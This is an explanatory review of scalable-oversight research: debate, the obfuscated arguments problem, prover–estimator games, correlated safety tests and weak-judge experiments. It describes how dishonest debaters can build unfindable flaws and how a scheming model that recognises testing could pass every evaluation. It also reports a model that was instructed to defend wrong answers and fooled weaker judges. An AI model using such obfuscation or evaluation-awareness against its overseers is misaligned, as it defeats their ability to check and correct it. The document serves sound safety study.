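*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics problems before human judges. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to fix several flaws in the debates. For example, dishonest debaters made vague statements and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them. When the debaters are models, the remedy is to save a copy of the debater at the time of each statement. The opponent can question this copy, which can't adjust its answers to fit what was said afterward because it hasn't seen it.

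They found no fix for the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can often build an argument so long that nobody can find the wrong step, even though everyone with the relevant knowledge can tell the conclusion is false.

Suppose a false conclusion rests on 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is wrong. The honest debater knows this but not which step it is, and can say only that each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If the judge checks 100 steps at random, there is a 90% chance that all of them are right. To have a 95% chance of finding the mistake, the judge has to check 950. A dishonest critic could make the same claim about each step of a sound argument, and a judge who checked 100 steps would usually find no mistake in either case.

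Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number used in cryptography research. A quick test proves that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can say that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. At least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could always tell which would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to fool judges, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard. But with the physics questions, they couldn't find a reliable way to tell such arguments from honest ones.

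In their recipe for these arguments, the debater picks a subclaim that sounds relevant, would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way.

The problem affects amplification too, because a person may choose subquestions that the model can't answer reliably. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough to survive a few. For example, if an argument has 1,000 steps and its conclusion can be false only when at least 200 of them are wrong, checking 20 random steps would expose a false conclusion about 99% of the time. But they think many important decisions don't rest on such arguments, partly because experts often rely on intuitions they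 can't fully explain to a layperson.

### A game about where the mistake might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the game so that the critic no longer has to find the mistake. A *prover* splits a claim into subclaims, and an *estimator* says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. In the example with 1,000 steps, it would go like this:

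1. The prover says that the whole argument is sound. The estimator gives this a 0% chance.
2. The prover splits the argument into ten blocks of 100 steps. The estimator gives each block a 90% chance of being sound, and adds that exactly one is unsound.
3. The prover picks a block, says that 90% is too low, and splits it into ten blocks of ten steps. The estimator gives each of these a 99% chance.
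4. The prover picks one of these blocks and splits it into single steps, which get 99.9% each.
5. The prover picks a step and says that 99.9% is too low. The judge checks it.

The prover gains 0.001 if the step is right and loses 0.999 if it is wrong. The prover can't find the wrong step either, so the step has a 99.9% chance of being right and a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which makes the average gain zero.

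The prover also earns a reward if the estimator contradicts itself between rounds. With *k* rounds left, the reward is

$$R_k=\rho^{-k}\,a_k\,(z_k-p_k)$$

Here *p*ₖ is the estimator's probability for the current claim, and *a*ₖ is 1 if the prover calls that probability too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. Code draws an answer to each subclaim from the estimator's new probabilities, and *z*ₖ is 1 if the claim is true given those answers and 0 otherwise. In the last round, *z* is the judge's verdict. The constant ρ gives later rounds more weight, so a prover who is honest throughout can recover earlier losses.

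The estimator must therefore specify how the subclaims are related. If it treated the ten blocks in step 2 as independent, their combined chance of being sound would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. This contradicts its original estimate of 0%, and the prover could exploit the difference.

The method has trouble with a sound argument of 1,000 steps. The estimator could give the same probabilities, and an honest prover would gain only 0.001 at the end. The difference in reward between a true conclusion and a false one would be tiny, so learning from it would take a huge number of debates.

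For this reason, the main theorem assumes *stability*. Let *z* be the true answers to the subclaims, *z*′ a set of answers that may contain errors, and *D* the rule that combines them. A decomposition is ρ-stable if

$$P(z'_i\neq z_i)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } i\quad\Rightarrow\quad P\bigl(D(z')\neq D(z)\bigr)\le\rho\,\varepsilon$$

The errors can be related in any way. If 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, overturning ten of the 40 leaves no majority. Choosing those ten at random gives each of the 40 studies a 25% chance of being overturned, but the conclusion fails every time, so ρ is 4. A claim that requires all ten of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10, because each subclaim could be wrong 10% of the time, with exactly one wrong each time.

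The theorem says that, with *d* rounds, a prover who can answer every subclaim and uses a stable decomposition earns an average of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

whatever the estimator does. For every prover strategy, there is also an estimator that limits the average reward to

$$\frac{P(\text{the prover's answer is right})}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta$$

where η is an error that a larger estimator can make smaller. If η is small enough, a prover who is right 70% of the time can earn at most about 70% of what an honest one is guaranteed, so training for reward favours right answers. The number of debates needed for a useful signal is roughly ρᵈ. With three rounds, that is 64 if ρ is 4 and 1,000 if ρ is 10.

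The limit on dishonest provers holds even without stability. This means the method may reject true claims whose only known arguments are fragile, as many mathematical proofs are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking the mathematical parts with a program such as Lean and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The theorem is still far from a working training method. The estimator's size can grow as 8^n, where n is the number of subclaims, and 8^n is already about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof also constructs the estimator using the true answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training would find it. The theorem originally had an error in its definition of stability, which three new co-authors found and corrected in a July 2026 revision.

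### Correct evidence that adds up to a wrong conclusion

The dependence between the ten blocks is a simple case of a more general problem. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues, all then at the UK AI Security Institute, consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research needed to decide whether the next, more capable model is safe. They argue that this research could lead people to trust a dangerous model even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

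They expect some subtasks to need judgement however finely people split the work. For example, researchers might train a small model to be deceptive and find a test that exposes it. Experts may disagree about how much this result shows about the next model, and misjudging this could undermine any safety assessment that relies on the experiment. Training agents on human approval doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice.

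The other difficulty is combining evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is *scheming*, meaning that it secretly pursues a hidden goal. An honest model always passes a certain test, and a scheming one passes it 10% of the time. (These numbers are made up.) If *x* is the chance that a scheming model passes every test, then the chance that a model which passes them all is scheming is

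$$\frac{0.2\,x}{0.2\,x+0.8}$$

With one test, *x* is 0.1 and the answer is 2.4%. If a second test is just as good and its errors are independent, *x* falls to 0.01. But suppose both tests fail for the same reason, which is that a scheming model sometimes realises that researchers are testing it. A model that realises this passes both, so *x* is still 0.1 and the second test adds nothing:

| Tests passed | Chance of scheming if errors are independent | Chance of scheming if all tests fail together |
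|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.4% |
| 10 | About 1 in 40 billion | 2.4% |

Each test report is correct, so a judge who checks them one at a time will find nothing wrong. The mistake is assuming that the tests are independent. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example of ten papers that all rest on the same theory of how models behave. They add that agents with the same weights and training data may make related errors even when their methods look different, and that the papers in a group can be jointly dependent even if every pair of them is independent.

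Selecting a few key papers would leave fewer connections to consider, but the result would then depend on who selects them. Another suggestion is to have agents produce a small number of new studies that capture what a large body of research found, so that people can check the new studies carefully.

Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods, including debate, don't handle related uncertainties well. The prover–estimator game addresses part of the problem because the estimator must state how the answers to subclaims depend on each other. But ten yes-or-no subclaims have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and a safety assessment could draw on hundreds of papers.

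They still think decomposition is useful as long as people can judge each subtask more accurately than the whole. It is an open question whether people can do this for safety research. Even if they can, the gain in accuracy may be too small. Suppose people judge a whole question correctly 60% of the time, and could instead judge four parts, all of which they must get right. If their errors are independent and they are right about each part 90% of the time, they get all four right about 66% of the time, which is slightly better. At 85%, they get all four right only 52% of the time, so judging the whole question would be better.

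### Debate with a weaker judge who sees everything

In many early debate experiments, the judge's main disadvantage was not being able to read a passage the debaters had read. Ought's film-review study hid text in the same way. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate helped less when judges could see the passage, so some of the benefit probably came from the debaters quoting it.

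In their own experiments, the judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer but was a weaker model. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, and another acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree. The judge then labelled the solution right or wrong, and this label could serve as the reward in training. For comparison, they also tested a setup called *consultancy*, in which the judge saw only the proposer's argument.

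The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a program could check. The last column shows how much debate improved the judge's score over consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions:

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Stronger model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
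| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain where debate helped, since the last pair has a larger gap than the third but its judge gained nothing. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and judges checked solutions less often once they had the critic's opinion, which they treated as evidence instead of testing. Five pairs are too few to be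 sure of this explanation. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the third pair also fell to 7.3 points.

Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it. Once the judge had seen one solution and one critique, further rounds of argument made no measurable difference and used more computation.

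This is better evidence about supervising stronger models than the studies that hid text provide, although the supervisor was a model, not a person. The researchers measured only the accuracy of the labels and left the effects of training on them for later work. The debaters could say what they believed, so none of them was trying to construct an obfuscated argument. It is unclear whether a single critique would be enough against a model trained to construct such arguments.

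### Accepting an answer only after enough checks

A person could also refuse to rely on arguments at all, however convincing, and count only checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out how many such checks are enough when the person sometimes makes mistakes. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and let *c* be the lowest chance that the person does it correctly. A false claim then passes one check with a probability of at most

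$$\bar q=1-c\,(1-q)$$

If every check has the same bounds, the person accepts a claim once it passes *n* checks in a row and rejects it if it fails any of them. The number *n* is large enough to bring *q̄*ⁿ down to the chosen limit, such as 5%. This limits the risk of accepting a false claim even if the model adapts its answers to what has happened so far.

This method can require an impractical number of checks. Suppose a model says that a conference schedule meets all 100 requirements for avoiding conflicts, and the organiser tests them at random. If only one requirement fails, a correct check finds it 1% of the time. If the organiser does 90% of checks correctly, *q̄* is 0.991, and getting the chance of missing the conflict below 5% takes 332 checks. Going through the whole list twice would take 200 checks and miss the conflict only 1% of the time, if the organiser's mistakes are independent.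 The organiser may also reject a sound schedule, since accepting it would require doing all 332 checks correctly.

Decomposition works much better for checking the product of two large matrices (grids of numbers). A standard test uses random numbers to compare the two sides of the calculation and exposes a wrong product at least half the time, even if only one entry is wrong. In the researchers' example, five of these tests limit the risk of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for a person who multiplies the matrices directly with the same total effort. But these figures depend on assumptions about how difficult each task is. When the researchers halved the assumed difficulty of direct multiplication, its risk fell to 3.4%.

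Like the schedule, an obfuscated argument has one flaw in one of many places, so random checks will probably miss it. The test for matrices works because a single error affects the result of so many possible tests. Nobody knows how to design such a test for most arguments in ordinary language.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one model questioned another, but without the formal checks or the rule for counting them. Both models could see the question, and the questioner was usually the weaker one. On difficult science questions, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong answer, and the weaker Haiku 4.5 accepted it in 6% of cases. When they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model, the rate rose to 9%, though the difference could be due to chance.

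The results were much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, even though Sonnet was now trying to answer correctly. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged, but only 25% of its right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when it questioned GPT-5.5 on the same problems, accepting 74% of the right answers, but it also accepted 37% of the wrong ones.
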